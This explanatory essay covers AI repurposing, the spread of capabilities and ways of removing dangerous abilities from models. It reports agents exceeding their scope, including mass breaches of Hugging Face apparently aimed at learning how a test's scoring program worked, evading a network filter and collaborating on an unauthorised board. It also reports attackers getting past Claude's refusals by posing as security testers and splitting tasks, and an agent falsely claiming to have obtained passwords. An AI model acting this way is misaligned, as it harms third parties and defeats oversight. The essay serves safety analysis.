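In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it identified as sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the attackers got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people intervening at a few decision points in each operation.

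Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the attackers posed as employees of a security firm testing its clients' defences and split the work into small tasks that each looked harmless. Honest security testers make similar requests every day, so a rule limiting the product to legitimate security work would not have separated them from the attackers. The model would still have had to judge who was asking based only on what they said about themselves.

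Nearly everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, and several security researchers complained that its report gave them no technical traces to check. The company also had a reason to overstate its model's ability and its own vigilance. But it reported some unflattering details too, including that the agent sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to verify its results. Anthropic eventually noticed the activity and closed the accounts.

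This kind of reversal doesn't require a general model. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by Urbina and three co-authors, describes an experiment with a program that proposes new drug molecules and normally avoids those it predicts to be toxic. For a conference on the security implications of new science, the researchers reversed that objective. In less than six hours, the program proposed about 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including known nerve agents. The researchers made none of them, and predicting that a molecule is toxic is much easier than producing a weapon. Still, the change took very little effort, and the researchers had worked in the field for years without giving the possibility much thought.

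The drug-discovery program was narrow AI that could propose molecules and do little else. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues more broadly that expertise in one dangerous domain is enough to cause a disaster. Specialised models can therefore be dangerous too, and some would need safeguards even in a world without general ones. However, the drug-discovery program could be repurposed only within chemistry, and only by people who already understood it. A general model can be put to many more uses by many more people, most of whom need no training to ask for them.

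### Agents that exceed their scope

In all these cases a person chose the new use, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed incidents in which their agents attacked or probed systems that nobody had told them to touch.

The largest incident took place in July, when agents undergoing a hacking test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, which METR concluded seemed mainly to be an effort to learn how the test's scoring program worked. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and sent questions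 to an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped the run. The Associated Press reported that other OpenAI agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

Anthropic had similar incidents. Anadolu Agency reported in July that three of the company's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, the earliest in April. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September, according to Reuters.

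These agents pursued a good result on the test OpenAI had set, but by methods and against targets that the testers had not allowed. This was more a failure of scope, meaning the limits on how a system may carry out its task, than a change of purpose. For a company that deploys an agent, it may matter just as much. The shop might ask an agent to get a late delivery moving and never imagine that it would try to log in to the courier's computers.

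Most of the reported incidents arose in testing or training, several of them in exercises where hacking was part of the task. A customer service assistant has a very different task and far fewer tools, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often one would do anything comparable. But developers watch their tests much more closely than a shop watches its chatbot, which may partly explain the shortage of reports from ordinary products.

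AISI ran a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulated environment and counted how often it completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment through software they depended on. The Next Web reports that this happened in 29.2 per cent of runs, against 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If the runs were independent, the chance of at least one such attack in ten runs would be about 97 per cent with Astra and 48 per cent with Sol.

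No real system was at risk, and OpenAI's filters for cyberattacks were switched off for Astra, so customers should not expect to see these rates. The difference between the two models is also hard to interpret because AISI counted completed attacks, which require a model both to start an attack and to be good enough to finish it. Astra may go out of scope more often than Sol, or it may succeed more often when it does. The risk to the target is higher either way, but a developer would need to know which explanation is right to fix the problem.

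### What holds repurposing back

Unreliability is probably the most common obstacle to using a model for a new purpose. A model that gets a new job right nine times in ten may be excellent for first drafts but useless for choosing military targets. Unreliability can also delay a product, as when OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which, according to Reuters, had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. But attackers can tolerate a lot of failure. The group that used Claude Code needed only some of its thirty attempts to work, while a bank using the same model for loan decisions would need nearly all of those decisions to be right.

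The work of integrating a system slows down legitimate users in particular. Johnston and colleagues argue that adoption depends on more than what a model can do, because people with the same model use it in different ways. Codex produced 99.8 per cent of the text that OpenAI's own staff generated with Codex and ChatGPT combined, compared with 63.3 per cent in other organisations and 16.5 per cent among individuals. Johnston and colleagues attribute such gaps to differences in access to files and systems, management expectations, skills and arrangements for checking the work. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* likewise describes leading firms that have the same models as everyone else but give agents more context and tools. However, a firm has to do much of the integration work only once. After the furniture shop has connected its assistant to its orders, its mail and the courier, adding another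 use takes little effort, and function creep becomes more likely.

Liability gives firms another reason for caution. Air Canada was held liable for a discount that its chatbot invented, and a hospital that repurposed a general assistant for diagnosis could face much larger claims. Liability is a weaker deterrent when the people harmed never find out that an AI system was involved, and weaker still against a foreign intelligence service.

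How well a contract works depends on what the supplier can see and whether it can withdraw the product. Anthropic could watch for misuse of Claude Code and close the spies' accounts, but it could not see what the military did with Claude Gov. It refused to sign new terms that would have approved the two forbidden uses, and lost its defence business as a result. The department could still look elsewhere, and Hegseth told the company in February that there were many other vendors, none of which had raised the same concerns.

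## How fast a capability spreads beyond the firm that built it

The Pentagon could look for another supplier because several firms sell models of roughly similar ability. More generally, according to Premise 5, comparable abilities soon reach people who aren't bound by the original firm's restrictions. How long this takes depends on how the ability spreads.

### How an ability gets out

A rival can build a similar model itself, though a shortage of specialised chips, training data or skilled researchers slows it down. The rival already knows that the result is possible and can often read how others achieved it. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, trained its model Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-5. This ratio is rough, because Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5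 and scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

Open-weight release spreads a capability faster still, because it takes only one willing developer. Once the weights are public, the developer can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and users can often train away its refusals. Hardware remains an obstacle. TechInformed reports that Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, as is common, the weights would take up 1.4 terabytes and need 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few people own such equipment, but many could rent it or pay a company to run the model for them.

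Other people can also build on a model once its weights are published. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, says in the model card for *GLM-5.3* that the model has the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that every improvement came from later training. The company reports that this training more than doubled the scores on tests of exploiting software flaws. Someone with enough computing power and skill could try similar training on the public weights of GLM-5.2. A test on release day therefore doesn't show how capable an open-weight model could become.

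Distillation requires many answers from a stronger model and a reasonably good model to train on them. In 2023 a Stanford team spent less than $600 making a chatbot called Alpaca by fine-tuning a small Meta model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. Later that year, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al.) found that such imitations copied the stronger model's style but did little to close the gap on tasks the examples didn't cover. Developers can slow distillation by looking for accounts that collect answers in bulk. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weaker at hacking than the leading US models. This is a guess, but a sensible one, because a model that refuses hacking requests gives a copier few examples to learn from.

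Stealing a model requires a weakness in the security of the developer or someone it trusts. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online for anyone to download. Unauthorised use of a model that stays on the developer's computers is less serious, because the developer can close the account. Large models have some protection against theft because they take a long time to copy. If a developer limits outgoing data to 100 megabits per second, copying 1.4 terabytes would take about 31 hours, which gives the developer some time to notice.

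As prices fall, more people can afford to use a capability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares what two models cost to run on hacking tasks that both solved every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost 28 cents. The comparison uses advertised prices, and DeepSeek's model did much worse on longer attacks. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 costs roughly half as much to run as the US models it rivals, and that security researchers are concerned that advanced hacking skills are becoming cheaper and easier to get.

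Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to fit on a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best AI models within a year of those models' release. That estimate predates the current generation, so it may not hold for the newest abilities, some of which depend on very long runs. For example, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for a single attempt at one of its simulated networks.

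### How far open-weight models lag

The gap between the best closed and open-weight models is the easiest part of capability diffusion to measure. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the gap had averaged four months since January. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Since the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. Epoch AI counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the resamples.

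Epoch AI's rule is generous, because it can count an open model as having caught up with a closed one even when the open model scores lower. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model released five months earlier, scored 153.5. Their uncertainty ranges overlap so much that the rule might treat them as level. When Epoch AI required the open model's own score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

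The true gap may be larger than either figure. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. Epoch AI also leaves out models with too few public results. Leading companies sometimes withhold their best model, which puts the measured frontier behind the real one.

AISI measured only hacking ability. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as cryptography or attacking websites. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. On simulated company networks, where an attack takes many steps, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimates that GLM-5.2 trails the best closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months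 for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The longer attacks are closer to what a criminal would want, but AISI treats them as weaker evidence because it has only a few test networks. A model that stalls halfway may lack hacking skill, or it may lose track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly. This error is in the opposite direction from Epoch AI's.

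The newest figure is from 16 October 2026, when Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of hacking benchmarks, had reached the level of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. This doesn't show that the gap has widened since July, because the two organisations used different tests. The lag also varies by task. In Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, open-weight models trail by about seven months.

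An average lag is a poor guide to how long a particular ability will stay restricted, because some abilities improve gradually and others improve suddenly. AISI warns that its result can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent leaps in hacking ability by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

### Mythos Preview by the calendar

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing, to find and fix flaws in important software. AISI's 32-step test network, "The Last Ones", allows a comparison between Mythos Preview and later publicly available models.

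| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since announcement | Complete attacks in AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview for partners | 0 | 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 for a newer version |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | 16 | 3 of 10 |
| 27 July | Moonshot's deadline for releasing Kimi K3's weights | 111 | 1 of 10 |

The figures for GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos Preview come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. Those for Kimi K3 come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint paper by AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

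On this test, a publicly released OpenAI model matched Mythos Preview's first result 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI could hardly have copied the ability in that time, since training a large model takes weeks or months. The two companies were evidently working towards similar results in parallel, and both had presumably had their models for some time before announcing them. Sixteen days is therefore a poor estimate of how long it takes to copy a model, but it does show that one company can achieve little by restricting its own model when a competitor is this close.

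GPT-5.5 didn't match the model that Anthropic's partners had. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview had an early version, whose hacking skill was very close to GPT-5.5's, and a later, much stronger version that went to the partners. The stronger version finished the attack in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the difference between six successes and three could easily be luck. If both models had the same chance of success and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded, a split at least this uneven would happen about 37 per cent of the time. But the stronger version also finished AISI's other test network in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done, and it scores clearly higher on Epoch AI's combined index of hacking benchmarks.

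The test is easier than a real attack because the model starts with access to the network, the designers have put a route to full control there, and the model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm.

Safeguards matter more when comparing what people could do with the models. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested closed US models with system-level safeguards switched off, to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The public versions have these safeguards on, so releasing a closed model publicly doesn't give everyone its full hacking ability. The institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot has since released the weights, so it can't add effective restrictions to copies that people already have.

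For someone who wants an unrestricted model that can complete this attack, the relevant interval is therefore closer to 111 days than to 16. Kimi K3 is also less reliable than the strongest US models, reaching step 17 on average compared with their 28.5. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success, ten independent attempts would give an attacker about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, although a real defender might notice the failures.

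Kimi K3 did worse at writing exploits. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The strongest models achieved this on an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none. So 111 days after the announcement, an open-weight model could sometimes finish the simulated attack but still lacked much of the exploit-writing skill that had made Mythos Preview famous.

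The delay may still have been useful. In the weeks after the announcement, Anthropic's partners searched their own software for flaws. Epoch AI cites a claim by one partner, the security company Palo Alto Networks, that models like Mythos Preview had done the equivalent of a year's testing in less than three weeks. AISI calls the lag between closed and open models a "preparation time" for defenders. How much protection it gives depends on whether defenders can fix the flaws and get the fixes to users before attackers catch up.

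Some developers of open-weight models have also briefly delayed releasing the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released the model's weights only after two weeks of testing with vetted security partners. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register to use their most capable hacking models, a restriction with no set end date. Baptista and Chen reported in August that Z.ai presented its release as a challenge to this approach, arguing that small security teams and open-source programmers need advanced defensive tools too.

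### Why use spreads more slowly than ability

A new ability won't necessarily be widely used. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, even if AI methods improve quickly. They distinguish between inventing methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products. They use "diffusion" to mean the growth of adoption, not the spread of the ability itself.

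Factories gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large improvements came nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, once owners had redesigned whole factories around production lines. Firms that use AI also have to change how people work, and much of what a firm knows isn't written down where a model could read it. AI products that work in testing can also fail in practice. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate during development but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that the doctor already suspected an infection.

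Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against judging adoption by how many people have tried a product. In August 2024, 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. The resulting gain in labour productivity was between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. The study behind these figures also found that people took up generative AI faster than personal computers, which 20 per cent of US adults had adopted three years after the first mass-market model. But a computer cost far more to try, and the comparison does not account for how many hours people spent using each.

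These figures fit the view that adoption is slow, at least when we measure it by how much people use AI at work. We can learn very little about misuse from them, because a small number of attackers can do a lot of harm without affecting an average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has a million ordinary firms and 1,000 criminal hacking groups. In a new model's first month, 50 of the groups and none of the firms start using it, so only about 0.005 per cent of these organisations have adopted it. But if each of those groups attacks 200 firms, and no two groups attack the same firm, 10,000 firms come under attack, or one in every hundred.

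The reasons for slow adoption also apply less to criminals. A hospital must protect patients' data, satisfy regulators and train its staff before it relies on a new tool. A ransomware gang, which locks up a victim's data and demands payment, doesn't need anyone's approval and can abandon a tool that fails. But the gang still has to choose targets, break into their networks and collect the money, and a model that does well on a test may be unreliable in an attack on a real company.

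Sceptics also reasonably point out, as Epoch AI reports, that GPT-5.5's launch did not lead to a cyber catastrophe. This is some evidence that people don't turn a dangerous ability into large-scale harm as soon as it appears. It is weaker evidence about unrestricted models, since the public version of GPT-5.5 has safeguards. Epoch AI itself thinks that if Mythos Preview's abilities were widely available, companies would probably have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

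### Resilience as a reply

Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from harm, whoever has the technology. They prefer this to keeping powerful models in a few hands because they expect such restrictions to be hard to enforce as more people learn to build capable models, and they worry that relying on a few companies would create single points of failure.

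Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most defences against misuse should be at the points where attacks arrive, because a model has little information about its user's purpose. A request for a persuasive email may come from a marketer or a fraudster, and the text can be harmless in itself. The bank or email provider often has better evidence, such as a false sender address or a link to an imitation website. Defenders can also use AI to search their own software for flaws before they release it.

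Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot adapt that quickly.

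The main difficulty for the resilience argument is that defences spread slowly for the same reasons as other technology, which follows from Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of adoption. If hospitals take years to adopt AI for diagnosis, they may not be much quicker to adopt it for security. Slow adoption by ordinary organisations can therefore increase the danger from fast adoption by a few attackers.

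Software updates show the problem on a smaller scale. Open-source developers often publish the code for a fix before users receive the update, and an attacker can study that code to find the flaw. On 29 October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. Even if every developer used AI to find flaws first, users would still be exposed in the days before the fix reached them.

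Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this is a reason to speed up updates and make hospitals easier to defend, since an attacker may find the same flaws without AI. They would be right, and a firm could start that work today without knowing which model will come out next. But the work takes time, and restricting a model can give firms some of that time. A firm that takes 60 days to install updates would finish too late if attackers matched a restricted model in 16 days, but about seven weeks early if attackers took 111 days.

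## Removing a dangerous ability from the model itself

The furniture shop can't change the weights of the model it licenses, but the developer can. A developer worried about biological weapons, for example, could keep the relevant texts out of the training data. It could use unlearning to remove what a finished model has learned from them. Or it could train the model to refuse dangerous requests.

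Anthropic acknowledges that refusals, and classifiers that screen messages, leave dangerous knowledge in the model, so a determined attacker may still reach it. Filtering the training data and unlearning are attempts to keep a dangerous ability out of the model or remove it. If they worked, no phrasing would get the ability out of the shop's assistant, because the underlying model would not have it.

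### Leaving dangerous text out of training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering by training several models from scratch. The models had the same design and 6.9 billion parameters each, and the researchers trained each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered text and others on versions without documents on the kinds of biology that could help someone make a weapon.

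To build the filter, the researchers had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The filter flagged every training document that contained two or more of those terms. The strict version removed everything it flagged, about 8 per cent of documents in the main stage of training and 9 per cent in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the final stage and restored those it judged harmless, which reduced the share removed from that stage to 5 per cent. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computation as training.

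The main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25 per cent, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

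The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, but the filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, another safeguard, which disrupts a trained model's internal processing of harmful text.

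O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone able to run a hundred could run thousands. They expect finding the text to train on to be harder. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. O'Brien's team also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, but this often raised the models' scores, perhaps because text that sounded like biology helped the models guess.

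Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made it much harder for the models to use the abstract, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with text supplied in the prompt.

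Filtering offers less protection once the assistant can read the web. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model with a search tool may add little danger, because its user could run the same search, but a novice who finds a paper still has to understand it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes someone who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule and needs a model only to explain the difficult parts, or to supply one detail that is harmless on its own. Filtering may still help, since a model that knows less of the surrounding biology should explain it less well.

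### What a filter costs and what it can't catch

A filter that catches nearly everything dangerous also removes a lot of harmless material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier catches 98 per cent of hazardous documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flags are hazardous. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reduced this loss by filtering individual tokens and keeping the rest of each document. The study used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In its largest models, filtering slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in training computation.

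The effect grew with model size. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend and offers a possible reason. A small model improves at any subject mainly by learning how language works, which it can do from any text. A larger model has already learned that and gains more from text on the subject itself, so it loses more when that text is missing.

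Larger models may also need more accurate filters. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that the number of planted documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow, so a filter with the same miss rate could let through enough to matter when the dataset is larger. Rathi and Radford found that filtering can tolerate labelling errors if the model gets enough training. Both findings could be right, because planted text is deliberately chosen for its effect on the model, unlike text that gets through because of careless labelling.

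The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering training data seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model doesn't learn precise scientific facts if it hasn't read the small share of documents that contain them, but it can pick up rudeness almost anywhere, since rudeness requires no particular facts. In two earlier studies, models trained on data filtered for toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke than unfiltered ones, possibly because a model has to recognise bad behaviour to avoid it.

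Several leading developers say they filter training data for harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much more modest safety filter, which removes personal data and content that is not safe for work, and leaves detecting "individual harms" for the future. For other dangers, Beam's developer relies on training after the main stage. It trained a separate model to follow its safety principles, then used distillation to combine that model's behaviour with the abilities of another.

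### Why unlearning tends to hide knowledge

Filtering the training data comes too late for a developer that has already spent tens of millions of dollars training a model. Bogen and colleagues point out that nobody can delete a fact from a model the way they would delete a row from a database, because the weights contain no separate entry for it. Researchers usually judge unlearning by comparing the result with a new model trained without the unwanted data. Developers can try to get a similar result for less money by changing the existing weights.

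The crudest method reverses ordinary training, adjusting the weights so that the model gets worse at predicting the unwanted text. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried this on Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. Its score on the WMDP biology questions fell from 83 to 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. But its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell, from 82 to 28 per cent, and the model could no longer solve any of the school mathematics problems in another test.

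A better-known method, called RMU, tries to disturb only the unwanted knowledge. It adjusts the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

‖h(hazardous text) − c·u‖² + α‖h(ordinary text) − h₀(ordinary text)‖²

Here h is the list of numbers that describes the activity in one layer of the network, and h₀ is the same list before unlearning. The vector u is a random direction unrelated to the meaning of the text, and c sets how far to push the activity in that direction. The first term is small when hazardous text produces activity that the later layers can't use. The second is small when ordinary text produces the same activity as before unlearning, and α sets the weight of this second term. On Qwen3.5, RMU cut the biology score to 44 per cent and left the MMLU score at 82.

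The researchers then fine-tuned the altered model on a general set of instructions and answers, with the life-science portions removed. Its biology score rose to 78 per cent. The new examples can hardly have taught it that much about weapons-related biology, so RMU must have left most of the knowledge in the weights and only made it hard to use.

Bogen and colleagues distinguish removing information from suppressing it in a model's output, and say that people often expect one to achieve the other. Even perfect removal of the data may not be enough. CommonCanvas, an image generator, was trained without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it could still draw something very like him because its training data included licensed personal photographs in which he appeared. A high-school chemistry course contains enough information to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, and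 few people would want to remove all chemistry from a model. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) also warn that a model may combine harmless pieces of information for a harmful purpose, and that unlearning the pieces could damage beneficial uses.

Bogen and colleagues therefore tell policymakers not to expect a model that can do "everything but X", citing Felten's argument about almost-general-purpose computers. They also thought unlearning was unlikely to improve significantly soon. Researchers have since made progress by controlling where in the network a model stores what it learns.

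### Storing knowledge where a developer can delete it

When a model trains on a piece of text, the training algorithm calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to make to each weight. Gradient routing controls which weights change. The developer reserves a small part of the network for a dangerous subject, and when the model trains on text labelled with that subject, the algorithm changes only the weights in that part. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero.

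Shilov and colleagues used an improved version of this method to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. They also switched off the reserved part whenever the model read text labelled as ordinary, so the rest of the network learned to work without it. To test how thorough the removal was, they fine-tuned the model on biology until it matched a model that had not had biology removed. This took 350 steps, the same as for a model trained on strictly filtered data, while a model treated with RMU needed only 50. The method required about 5 or 6 per cent more computation to reach the same general ability.

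The method also works well despite labelling mistakes. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish, but left a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as if it had read fewer than one million tokens of it. Once the reserved part had specialised in Spanish, it also absorbed most of what the model learned from the unlabelled stories. If a filter had missed the same stories, the model would have learned from all of them.

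Roland and colleagues gave a model four removable modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The developer can switch on any combination, so one training run yields 16 versions of the model, whereas filtering the training data would take a separate run for each. In models of up to five billion parameters, switching off a module had nearly the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data.

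When half the training data had no labels, the modules did better than filtering. With its module off, the model predicted text on a removed subject about as well as an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through training, while a filtered model did as well as one 85 per cent of the way through. The model with its module off was still far from ignorant of the subject, though some of its performance reflects general skill with language. Roland and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text, and don't know whether the later training that turns a model into an assistant would blur the separation. At the time of publication, Anthropic, where two of the researchers work, had not applied the method to its production models.

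In October 2026, Jin and colleagues reported a way to do something similar to a finished model. Their method, REX, works on models that split each layer into many small networks, called experts, and use a router to pick a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5 has 256 experts per layer and uses eight at a time. REX adds eight more, copied from those the router picks unusually often for hazardous text, and trains the router to send hazardous text to the copies. The developer then deletes the copies and applies RMU lightly to what remains. The table gives Qwen3.5's scores on the WMDP questions, where guessing scores 25 per cent.

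| Subject and method | Original model | After removal | After ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, RMU | 83.2% | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Biology, REX | 83.2% | 32.4% | 42.8% |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 57.6% | 27.5% | 40.6% |
| Cybersecurity, REX | 57.6% | 28.2% | 27.3% |

REX did much better than RMU, but its results varied by model. On Intern-S2, the biology score fell to 30 per cent and then rose back to 55. Removing biology also lowered Qwen3.5's MMLU score from 82.4 to 77.2. The paper's headline figure, a change of less than three points, excludes the damage done before the deletion.

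The last column of the table shows that a developer can keep improving a model without bringing the hazardous knowledge back, but not how well the removal would survive if other people fine-tuned the released model. In the REX rows, the researchers fine-tuned the model with the extra experts still attached, so that the experts could absorb any hazardous material, and then deleted them. A developer could do the same before a release. Someone who downloads the public version has no such experts to attach, so fine-tuning would change the remaining weights directly.

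### Biology facts and hacking skill

Specialised biology is a good candidate for removal because much of it consists of experimental results that a model can't deduce from novels and news reports. The documents containing it are a small share of the training data, and most customers wouldn't notice their absence. In the tests by Jin and colleagues, ten biology and health subjects made up 15 per cent of the MMLU questions but accounted for 57 to 75 per cent of the loss in performance, depending on the model. A vaccine company would notice that loss, but a developer could offer it a version with the module switched on. The furniture shop could use the other version and lose almost nothing.

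These results measure performance on multiple-choice questions and text prediction, which is only a proxy for the ability to help make a weapon. A more capable model might also use the chemistry and biology it still knows to work out more of what was removed. But removal could plausibly contain this kind of knowledge, which the shop's instructions can't do.

Finding software flaws is different because there is no small set of documents to leave out of the training data. Suppose the shop's checkout accepts an order for minus two sofas and credits the customer with the price. A programmer checking the code wants the model to notice this, and so does a thief who has the code. To do so, the model needs to understand what the program does with an unexpected number, which it can learn from ordinary code, bug reports and arithmetic. Like Felten's designer, who would have to remove addition to prevent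 multiplication, a developer would have to remove much of what makes the model good at programming.

The low cybersecurity scores in the table don't contradict this, because they come from questions about facts. Roland and colleagues likewise trained their cybersecurity module on research papers, while the main part of the model learned from a large collection of computer code. A model might forget everything in those papers and still spot the order for minus two sofas. Roland and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to cleanly separate an unwanted ability from a wanted one when the two overlap heavily. There is also less research on removing abilities. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most work on unlearning concerns specific facts.

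A developer may be able to withhold some hacking skills. The comparison of Opus 5 with Mythos 5 suggests that writing exploits takes separate practice, which a developer could leave out of training. But security testers also pay for exploit writing, because a working exploit proves that a flaw matters. And if the weights are public, someone else can add the practice, much as Z.ai did when it turned the base of GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3.

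Any good programming model is likely to keep its ability to find flaws, so its developer has to rely on controlling who uses the model and what they do with it.

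## Whether rules should attach to the use, the model or the developer

A developer that can't remove hacking skill from a good programming model can still control who uses the model and for what. Governments can require such control, but people disagree about what the rules should apply to. A law could cover particular uses of AI, such as hiring, models trained with a lot of computation, or the companies that build the most capable models. Most product law is based on how a product is used, and it depends on manufacturers saying in advance what the product is for.

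### Why product law relies on intended purpose

Suppose a company sells a thermometer for checking fevers. Because the company has declared that use, it can test the thermometer at body temperatures and warn buyers not to put it in an oven. A regulator can check whether the tests cover the declared use. If someone puts the thermometer in an oven anyway, a court has a basis for deciding who was at fault.

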